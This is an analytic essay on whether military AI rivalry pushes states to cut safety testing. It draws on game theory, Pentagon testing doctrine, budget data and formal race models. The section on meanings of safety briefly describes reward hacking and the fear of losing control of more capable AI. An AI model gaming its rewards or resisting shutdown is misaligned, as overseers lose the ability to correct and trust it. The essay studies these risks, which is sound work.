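# The race-to-the-bottom argument on safety in military AI competition

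## What does the race-to-the-bottom argument claim?

People who make the race-to-the-bottom argument on safety claim that rivalry pushes states to field military artificial intelligence (AI) with less testing than each would choose on its own, leaving all of them less safe. Military AI here means software that recognizes targets, sifts intelligence, advises commanders or steers uncrewed vehicles. The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from law and economics, and defense writers such as Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, have applied it to weapons.

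Suppose a state has built an AI targeting aid that scans drone video and marks what it classifies as enemy rocket launchers. The army can field it now or spend a year testing it in fog, over cities, against decoys, and with ordinary soldiers instead of engineers at the screens. A rival is building a similar aid and faces the same choice. If both wait, both get a tool they understand better and neither falls behind. If only one waits, it may spend a year with slower artillery than its rival. Neither government knows much about the other's testing, so each has to guess whether the other will wait.

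### The argument in steps

1. Safety work costs time or performance. A year of tests is a year without the targeting aid, and a cautious version that marks nothing when the picture is unclear will miss launchers that a bolder version would catch.
2. Being first or faster matters. The state that fields a working aid earlier expects an edge in a war, or in the bargaining that goes on while war is possible.
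3. Each state fears that the other will rush. It has only a poor view of the rival's testing, and a promise to wait binds nobody.
4. Part of the harm from a failure falls on others, or the state discounts it. If the aid marks a bus as a launcher, foreign civilians die. If it sets off a clash that nobody wanted, the rival and the neighbors suffer too. Leaders may also give an accident that might happen less weight than a lead they can already see slipping.
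5. Each state therefore tests less than it would alone. Since both do so, neither gets the lead for which it gave up safety, and both now own weapons that they understand less well.

The race-to-the-bottom argument claims that rivalry makes states test their military AI less than they would if they had no rival to worry about, and that this leaves all of them worse off. The comparison is with what the same state would do without a rival, which may fall well short of perfect care. An army that tests badly because its budget is small or its engineers are overconfident does not fit the argument, because rivalry is not the cause. Neither does a state that takes a risk by cutting its tests and wins a lasting lead, because that state ends up better off.

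The argument can hold even if a failure would harm only the state that caused it. That state might still accept more risk when a rival is close behind, because waiting has also become dangerous. But if others would suffer part of the harm, the state has less reason to limit the risk, and its choices move further from what would be best for everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes both competition and harm to others in its formal model of such a race.

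### The older race to the bottom

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs the relations between its managers and shareholders. States earn money from incorporations and can compete for them by making their laws more favorable to managers. One round of this competition ended when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's laws with seven statutes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Race to the bottom*. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that such competition lowered standards overall. Justice Louis Brandeis (1933) took up the idea in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, when the Supreme Court struck down a Florida tax on chain stores.

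The law professor William Cary revived the charge in 1974, this time against Delaware. The law review article *Delaware as Demon* summarizes his argument that Delaware would change its statutes to match any state whose law might attract corporate managers. In his account, the possibility that another state would offer more attractive law was enough to lower standards. Similarly, a country may cut its tests of military AI because a rival might be cutting them, even if the rival is testing with great care. Legal scholars still disagree about whether competition among American states made corporate law worse, so calling a contest a race to the bottom does not establish where it will lead.

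More recent writers apply the idea to companies that develop AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the race starts when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. If one company shortens its safety tests to release sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same. A government might be able to stop this by binding all the companies on its territory, just as the national standards Cary wanted would have bound every American state. Sovereign states have no such authority above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about AI, arguing that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but hardly beyond the borders of a single state.

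### The security dilemma

The lack of a common authority causes what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Locks and window bars protect a household without threatening anyone but burglars. Britain, however, needed a navy to keep shipping lanes open, and a fleet large enough to do that also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended.

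Jervis quotes an example of this reasoning from a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so the advantage lay with building. The memorandum omitted the case in which neither country built, which would have saved both of them money. A defense ministry that asks only what happens if the rival fields its targeting aid first also overlooks the case in which neither side fields one.

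Jervis used two standard games to sort out such situations. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted by a passing rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. With "test" for cooperation and "rush" for defection, state A ranks the four possible outcomes as follows, where 1 is best:

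| What the states do | A's ranking in the Stag Hunt | A's ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 1 | 2 |
| A rushes, B tests | 2 | 1 |
| Both rush | 3 | 3 |
| A tests, B rushes | 4 | 4 |

The two columns differ only in the top two places, but this difference determines whether reassurance can help with the fear in the third step. In the Stag Hunt, a state rushes only because it fears that its rival will, so it would test if it were sure its rival would too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, reassurance does not help, because A does better by rushing whatever B does. Jervis notes that if the players expect to repeat the game indefinitely, it comes to resemble the Stag Hunt, and cooperation becomes possible.

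In both games, a state does worst when it tests while its rival rushes, and Jervis thought fear of this outcome was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. The fear is weaker for a state that would survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. An army can finish testing its targeting aids if falling a year behind would do it little harm, but it probably won't if it expects to lose the war in that year.

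The security dilemma by itself is about arms. Two states caught in it could pile up weapons against each other and still test every one thoroughly. The race-to-the-bottom argument adds that testing is one of the things they give up to keep pace.

### What testers do, and who decides

Armed forces test weapons in stages. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes developmental testing as work by contractors and the government that gives feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. Later, but before full-rate production or deployment, the government runs operational testing in realistic conditions to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for use. Engineers who measure the targeting aid's accuracy on recorded video are doing developmental testing. Giving the aid to an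 ordinary artillery unit on a muddy range, with an opposing team that hides its launchers, is operational testing.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the same distinction. It defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, which has to show how the weapon would serve typical military users. The statute also creates the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees this work. The director is independent of the officials responsible for buying and developing weapons, can take concerns directly to the secretary of defense, and may advise on developmental testing but not run it.

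Tests contribute to assurance, which is the evidence from tests and analysis that a system will behave as intended in the conditions where it will be used. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations that work with it, define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job within a defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". They stress the word "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk, which means somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

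*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) divides the case for a system into claims about what must hold, evidence from observation, and an argument for why test evidence supports a claim about the system in the field. It treats the decision to field the system as separate from testing. An authority outside the test organization usually makes that decision, weighing the testers' judgment against military need, cost and schedule. Competitive pressure could therefore affect safety at more than one point. A state might run fewer tests, rely too heavily on results from a desert range when judging how a system would perform in a city, or keep its test program unchanged and accept a worse result, which a count of tests would not detect.

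### Why machine learning is harder to test

In conventional software, programmers write the rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains that a machine learning system instead derives its logic from patterns in training data. The resulting system may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything to a person reading them.

In practice, testers can try only a sample of conditions and must infer the rest. This works well for an aircraft because its behavior changes smoothly within known limits of altitude, speed and weather, and engineers can use physics to predict where trouble is likely, for instance near the speed of sound. Machine-learning models often lack this smoothness, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A tiny change in the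 input can flip the output, and regions of bad performance may be scattered among regions of good performance, with no theory to predict where. Suppose the targeting aid works at noon and at dusk. A tester could reasonably conclude that a conventional sensor would also work at four in the afternoon, but that conclusion is much weaker for a learned model. Standard statistical designs that estimate performance between test points tend to make the system look more predictable than it is.

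The guidebook therefore calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. Ordinary trials can establish the average, but testers have to search for the worst case, often by acting as the enemy and choosing each test based on the results of the last. This search takes time and skilled people, which matters for the first step of the argument because the harder a system is to test, the more time and staff a state saves by skipping part of the work.

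Removing the human operator creates additional testing problems, which the Pentagon covers in a separate volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools, are even harder to test with existing methods. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory changes slightly from week to week, even if nobody alters it. The Pentagon's December 2024 operational testing manual left out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them matured.

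### Three meanings of "safety"

People who argue about a race to the bottom on safety do not always mean the same thing by "safety". Often they mean reliability in use. A targeting aid is reliable in this sense if it runs when soldiers switch it on and finds launchers about as often as its makers promised. Even reliability is harder to measure than it was for older equipment, because software does not wear out and its errors do not follow the usual failure curves.

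Protection from accidents is different from reliability. The Department of Defense's manual uses the term "system safety" for minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could needlessly harm users, equipment or other systems. The race-to-the-bottom argument needs a broader definition that also covers harm to civilians and third countries. A targeting aid that finds every launcher but also marks ambulances as targets is reliable at its main task, yet it endangers everyone nearby. An aid that never marks anything causes no wrongful strikes, but it is useless.

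Safety can also mean behavior that stays within human intent. The Pentagon calls such a system "governable", meaning that it does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage it or shut it down when it misbehaves. A system can score well and still be unsafe in this sense. In "reward hacking", for example, a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its training rewards it, collecting the reward without doing the task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is mainly concerned with this kind of safety, as are other writers who fear that people could lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. A state could maintain one of the three kinds of safety while letting another decline, so a finding about hit rates does not settle a dispute about control.

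### What would test each step

The delay caused by safety work can be estimated partly from records of how long operational testing has held up new weapons. Formal models address whether being first matters enough for a rational state to give up safety, and they help to show when rivals would hold back instead. The fear that a rival is rushing raises the questions of whether knowing more about that rival makes the race safer and whether one state's own standards can slow the race. The step about harm to others depends on who is harmed when a military AI system fails.

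The conclusion needs evidence of its own. We need to know whether armed forces are now cutting testing to gain speed, and whether the pressure they feel is an arms race or a race to cut safety. We also need to know whether properties that ordinary use seldom reveals would erode before the reliability that commanders see every day. Any version of the argument must also be consistent with the US Navy's decision to tighten submarine safety in the middle of the Cold War.

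## Is the danger an arms race or a race to cut safety?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he argues that states are competing to adopt military AI but spending too little on it for the competition to be an arms race. He thinks the competition could still lead them to cut safety by fielding AI before they have finished testing it, and that this could do them a lot of harm.

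### Wallace's test

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace required abnormally fast growth in military spending in two or more countries at the same time. The growth had to come from competition between the countries rather than domestic causes, and the countries had to have roughly comparable forces and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. The definition excludes ordinary modernization, such as an army replacing its old targeting software with AI, even if the army does so with a rival in mind.

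According to Scharre, the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race on comparable forces and linked policies, but not the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion for AI research and development in the 2020 US defense budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total.

That figure is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's thresholds are growth rates. Doubling AI spending in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's whole budget by only 0.7 percent, so AI was too small to push total spending into abnormal growth. But a small program can grow very fast, and the people running it can rush, without much effect on the total. The 0.7 percent is therefore decent evidence against an arms race but very weak evidence about haste.

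### What Scharre fears instead

Scharre fears that AI will make war too fast for people to control. If one side lets machines make decisions in seconds, the other may feel it has to do the same. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors' "Terminators" made worse decisions than people but made them faster. Scharre compares this to high-speed stock trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody can halt a war that way. A war could get out of control like this even if both sides had tested every system thoroughly, because the trouble would come from how the two sides' systems react to each other.

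Scharre also fears that militaries will rush new weapons into service, which is the race to the bottom on safety. Armed forces are used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. Commanders weigh such losses against the value of training or of a new weapon. They know the accident rate for familiar equipment, but nobody knows it for new technology, and an organization that badly wants a weapon may convince itself that the rate is low. Scharre notes that sociologists have used this kind of self-deception to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

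Scharre concedes that some pressures favor safety. Soldiers want weapons they can trust, and commanders want control over their own forces. Military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even if that makes it larger or heavier. He thinks that without competition, armed forces might manage the safety problems of AI more or less satisfactorily. His argument therefore depends on how much competition makes them rush.

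Military bureaucracies can be slow overall and still rush testing. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to get from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, later called this "acquisition malpractice". A program can lose years to contracts and redesigns, then try to win back a few months by cutting tests.

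### The V-22 Osprey

Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. A rotor aircraft that descends too fast can sink into its own turbulent wake and lose lift, a known hazard called vortex ring state. The program planned 103 tests of this hazard but ran 33, which congressional auditors blamed on schedule pressure. In April 2000 a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 service members. It was one of four crashes during development, which killed 30 people in total.

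The other 70 tests might not have prevented the crash, but this is about as direct a link between skipped tests and a fatal accident as one could expect to find. The program's leaders also had reason to be careful, because the people at risk were American troops.

The V-22 is much weaker as evidence about rivalry. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could, but that deadline came from the American budget process. By the time of the crash, the Soviet Union had been gone for more than eight years, and no other country was about to field a tiltrotor. The case shows roughly what an armed force does without a close competitor, and that is the baseline for measuring a race to the bottom.

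That baseline has two possible readings. If a budget deadline was enough to cut two thirds of a test series, fear of losing a war might lead a military to cut even more. Alternatively, domestic pressures may already lead militaries to cut so much that a rival makes little difference. The V-22 case doesn't show which reading is right. Scharre also mentions self-driving cars and commercial airline autopilots, where companies hurried to beat their competitors to market. But Scharre says only that this rivalry may have played a role in the accidents, and companies competing for customers are in a different position from militaries preparing for war.

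### Has the spending surged?

In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that the competition was still "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. Again relying on Bloomberg's work, he put AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and said this share was too small to make AI even a priority. He called the contest an "adoption competition" instead. He estimated that the leading American and Chinese laboratories were perhaps six to twelve months apart, while the US military was five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI, so a lead of a few months in the laboratory meant very little by comparison. He kept his separate warning about an arms race in speed.

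Six months later the Pentagon asked for far more money. The totals below are from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), published by the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The growth rates are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Annual budget ($bn) | One-time money ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 848.3 | 13.6 | 861.9 | |
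| 2026, enacted | 857.6 | 151.5 | 1,009.1 | 17% |
| 2027, requested | 1,100.0 | 350.0 | 1,450.0 | 44% |

Total American military spending grew by more than Wallace's 10 percent threshold in 2026, even after inflation. Nearly all of that growth came from one-time funding, and the annual budget grew by only about 1 percent.

For 2027 the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link commanders across the services, about 4 percent of its total request. Of that, $46 billion was one-time funding for AI infrastructure such as computing centers. Without it, the AI share falls to about 1 percent of the annual budget, which matches Scharre's earlier figure. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the old 0.7 percent, because Bloomberg counted only research and development.

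The proposed increase for drones is even sharper. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) called this apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. But much of the money is not for AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down a one-time drone request of $53.6 billion, nearly all of the group's total. It includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

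The one-time requests for AI and autonomy totaled $102.5 billion, about a tenth of the 2026 budget. If Congress had approved them, Scharre could no longer have said that military AI spending was too small to drive an arms race, at least on the American side.

Congress seems unlikely to agree. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the one-time bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, roughly the same as in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, a small fraction of the request but 13 times what the group had the year before. Whether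 these budgets show an arms race depends on which budget line one looks at.

Wallace also required that the growth come from rivalry, and much of this growth has other causes. The 2027 request included about $30 billion to repair barracks and other facilities, and the war with Iran had added new costs. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war even took money away from AI by draining the accounts that pay for command software. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software, so he has an interest in the matter. Finally, Wallace's test requires a matching surge in a rival country. Scharre told Rodriguez that the Pentagon itself has no good figure for its AI spending, and outsiders are unlikely to have a better one for China's.

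An arms race is still distinct from a race to cut safety, because one concerns how much states buy and the other how well they check it. A state could triple its drone budget and spend part of the increase on test ranges, or it could skip the tests on a single cheap piece of software. Scharre's claim that no arms race is under way has weakened, however. The numbers clearly supported it in 2021, but now it depends on what Congress passes and what China is spending.

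A surge in spending could still make rushed fielding more likely. An office with many times more money also needs more testers, and skilled testers are harder to find than drones. But the one-time money would put less pressure on program managers than the V-22's funding deadline did. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the Pentagon chose one-time money partly for flexibility about when to commit the funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the previous one-time money almost a year after Congress passed it.

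### Is there a race at all?

Some critics think "race" is the wrong word. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that military AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. A country could win for good only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently, which would mean a war of domination. Leads also tend to be short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the release showed its competitors which approach to pursue. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to factories and know-how that are difficult to copy.

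This objection differs from Scharre's. Wallace's definition does not require a finish line, and the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War had none. Countries can also have reason to hurry without one. A general who expects a war next spring will want a six-month lead, even if it will certainly be gone by the following winter. And if Scharre is right that the contest is over adoption, the advantage lies in an army's skill in using AI, which may be as hard to copy as the know-how behind a stealth aircraft. Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to think that rushing gains a country less than politicians believe, but a smaller gain can still tempt a government to skip tests.

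They also argue that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma, in which each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. In 2021, Scharre advised states not to claim that there is an "AI arms race", since such claims may encourage others to take shortcuts. If this is right, a race to cut safety can start without an actual arms race, as long as officials believe there is one.

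It is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is thin.

Arbel and Tokson quote American politicians who cite the race as a reason for light regulation, which shows that the argument is popular. They do not identify any military test that was cut because of the argument, or any Chinese decision that followed from it. An official who wanted fewer tests for some other reason could use the race as a convenient justification.

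### Race talk as an excuse

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI.

Their argument depends on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. Safety engineers still use numerical limits. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act.

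Nobody has agreed on such numbers for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers instead use general tests of what a model can do, and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Neither measures how often a targeting aid will mistake a bus for a launcher. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and the two researchers want the same for military AI. They criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense. It ended with the creation of an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation" that has published little about its test methods.

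The Cold War comparison supports Scharre's argument in one respect. The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race by almost any definition, and Americans still set explicit safety limits for nuclear technology, so an arms race evidently does not have to lower every safety standard. But Starr's limit was for power stations, not weapons, and he observed that military organizations judge risk on a different scale from democratic governments. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how carefully anyone tested weapons.

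Scharre argues that officials cut tests because they fear a rival, while Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies that want to sell AI invoke the rival to get past the tests. If China could somehow prove that it tests its military AI thoroughly, frightened officials could relax, but a company with something to sell would look for another argument. If the rivalry is only an excuse, standards would have fallen without it, so the bad testing isn't the result of a race to the bottom. In practice both motives are probably at work, since an excuse works best on officials who are already afraid. Khlaaf and Myers West show in detail how developers have changed the meaning of terms such as "safety case", but they don't show how much of the change would disappear without China.

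### The case for hurrying

Many American politicians think the race is real and that losing it is the greater danger. Arbel and Tokson quote several of them to disagree with them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

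This does not refute Scharre's account of the danger. Hegseth openly accepts less safety in exchange for speed and judges the trade worthwhile. He could be right in a particular case, because another year of tests does not help an army that loses a war for lack of a targeting aid. Neither wants the United States to stay out of the competition, but they disagree about whether sacrificing safety for speed makes a country stronger.

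Even if the United States is dangerously slow to adopt military AI, it could gain very little by testing less, for two reasons. First, a rival can cancel any lead by cutting its own tests, a possibility the politicians' statements leave out. Second, testing may not be what is slowing the US military down. If it is five to ten years behind in adopting AI, as Scharre estimates, saving a few months on tests would close little of the gap. Lackey, who also wants faster adoption, blames a lack of money.

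## Why would a rational state give up safety to win?

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to show why a sensible government might cut safety tests even though a rival can cancel any lead by cutting its own. Theirs is a costly-safety race model, a formal model in which a competitor's effort on safety lowers its own chance of winning. Nobody in the model panics or gets the facts wrong. They were thinking of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they meant the model for any technology race in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

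### The model with two states

Suppose two states are racing to build a new military system. Each has a capability x, a single number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the work, so a state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level:

performance = x − s

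The state with the higher performance wins and uses its system. If the winner chose safety level s, the system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser never uses its system, so its safety level has no direct effect on the risk.

A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and both states get 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins without a disaster, the state gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it loses when its rival wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a competitor regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

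Suppose also that both states know each other's capabilities. The more capable state is the leader, the other is the laggard, and D is the gap between their capabilities. Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a gap of 0.2 equals a fifth of the advantage a state gains by dropping every precaution.

### How far safety falls

Let the gap be 0.2 and the enmity 0.8, and let both states begin with complete safety. The leader wins and gets 1, and the laggard gets 0.2. But if the laggard lowers its safety to just under 0.8, it overtakes the leader and gets almost 0.8 instead. The leader then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, which gives the laggard a reason to cut again.

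This stops before safety reaches zero. When the leader's safety is s, the laggard has to go below s − D to win, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays only while

s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

Once the leader's safety has fallen to D/e, the laggard gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can keep complete safety and still win. The leader's safety is therefore min(1, D/e), as Armstrong and colleagues found. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to states building military technology and gives the laggard's safety as 1 − e times the leader's.

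| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |

In each row the two performances are equal, and the leader wins the tie. Neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. In the second row, the leader gets 0.25. If it cut its safety further, it would still win, but with a greater chance of disaster. If it added any precautions, it would lose to a laggard with a safety level of 0.05 and get only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The laggard gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 by losing. It could win by cutting its safety below 0.05, but then it would get less than 0.05.

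Both states are much worse off than with complete safety. The leader gets 0.25 instead of 1 and the laggard 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the leader wins in either case. This is a race to the bottom on safety in the strict sense. It doesn't depend on either state ignoring harm to others, since both lose everything in a disaster.

The leader and the laggard have different reasons for cutting safety. The leader would most prefer that both be careful, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt, and cuts safety only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. The laggard is tempted to cut safety even if it is certain that the leader will be careful, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The leader therefore needs the laggard to promise caution, but the laggard has good reason to break that promise.

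### What makes the race more dangerous

The table shows that close races are dangerous. Races are close more often when capability matters less compared with cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.8, if the two capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.8, the average disaster risk is 67 percent. If they fall between 0 and 2, large gaps are more common and the average is 35 percent. More competitors make a close second place more likely. With five competitors instead of two, the average risk in the first case rises from 67 to 83 percent.

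In the original model, the better performer always wins, by however little. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. In their version, the chance that state A beats state B is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's performance − B's performance)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 88 percent of the time if m is 20. If m is 0, the winner is a coin toss and nobody has a reason to give up any safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that higher decisiveness usually means a more dangerous race, because cutting a corner is then more likely to change who wins.

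They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission then. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It later went ahead with the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

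I don't think this is strong evidence for the model.

The scientists did calculate the danger before the test and found it improbable, so they did not skip the most important check. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg, also mention that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those risks. As with the V-22, people cut corners after the race that might have excused it was over.

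### A longer race, with customers

The competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and get nothing until the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who race over many rounds and earn money along the way. In each round, a developer can play safe, which costs 1 and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and, in the main example, moves it at speed 1.5. The two developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a prize of 10,000.

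Unsafe play carries two risks. The first is a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned. A developer that plays unsafe half the time is half as likely to suffer one as a developer that always does. The second is that others may find out about the unsafe play. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that customers then refuse the product because of safety concerns. The developer earns nothing from the market in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market.

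This second risk can make safety the better choice. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns 1 per round, while an unsafe one earns 2.4 if nobody finds out. If others find out 60% of the time, the unsafe developer averages 0.96, slightly less than the safe one.

But customers hardly matter in a short race. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the whole market. Suppose that constant unsafe play carries a 60 percent chance of a setback. Leaving out the small market income, a developer's average earnings per round are:

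| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer earns more by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does, but when both play unsafe they get 30 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both played safe.

Han and colleagues worked out when this conflict arises. If unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, but safe play spreads only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). At a speed of 1.5, the conflict therefore arises when the chance is between 33 and 78 percent, and from about 67 percent upward within that range the game is a Stag Hunt. Below 33 percent, both developers gain from the extra speed, and forcing them to be careful would make them worse off. Above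 78 percent, the danger to themselves is enough to keep them careful.

The developers in this model tend to copy whoever is earning more, with some mistakes and experiments, rather than calculate an equilibrium. A race to the bottom can therefore arise from imitation as well as from careful reasoning, so the result of Armstrong and colleagues seems to depend less on its assumptions about rationality.

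In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the best strategy depends mainly on market income. If others find out about unsafe play half the time, a developer that is always safe does better than one that is always unsafe at any level of setback risk. If nobody ever finds out, the chance of a setback must be above 64 percent for the safe developer to do better. Developers that begin safe and then copy their rival's last move can withstand unsafe rivals at lower levels of risk. A distant finish can therefore favor safety, but much of the effect depends on customers finding out about unsafe play and leaving.

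### States have no regulator above them

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated what a rule that binds every company could achieve in a scenario where three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If the companies race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the 75 percent figure, which Gan took from another group's scenario.

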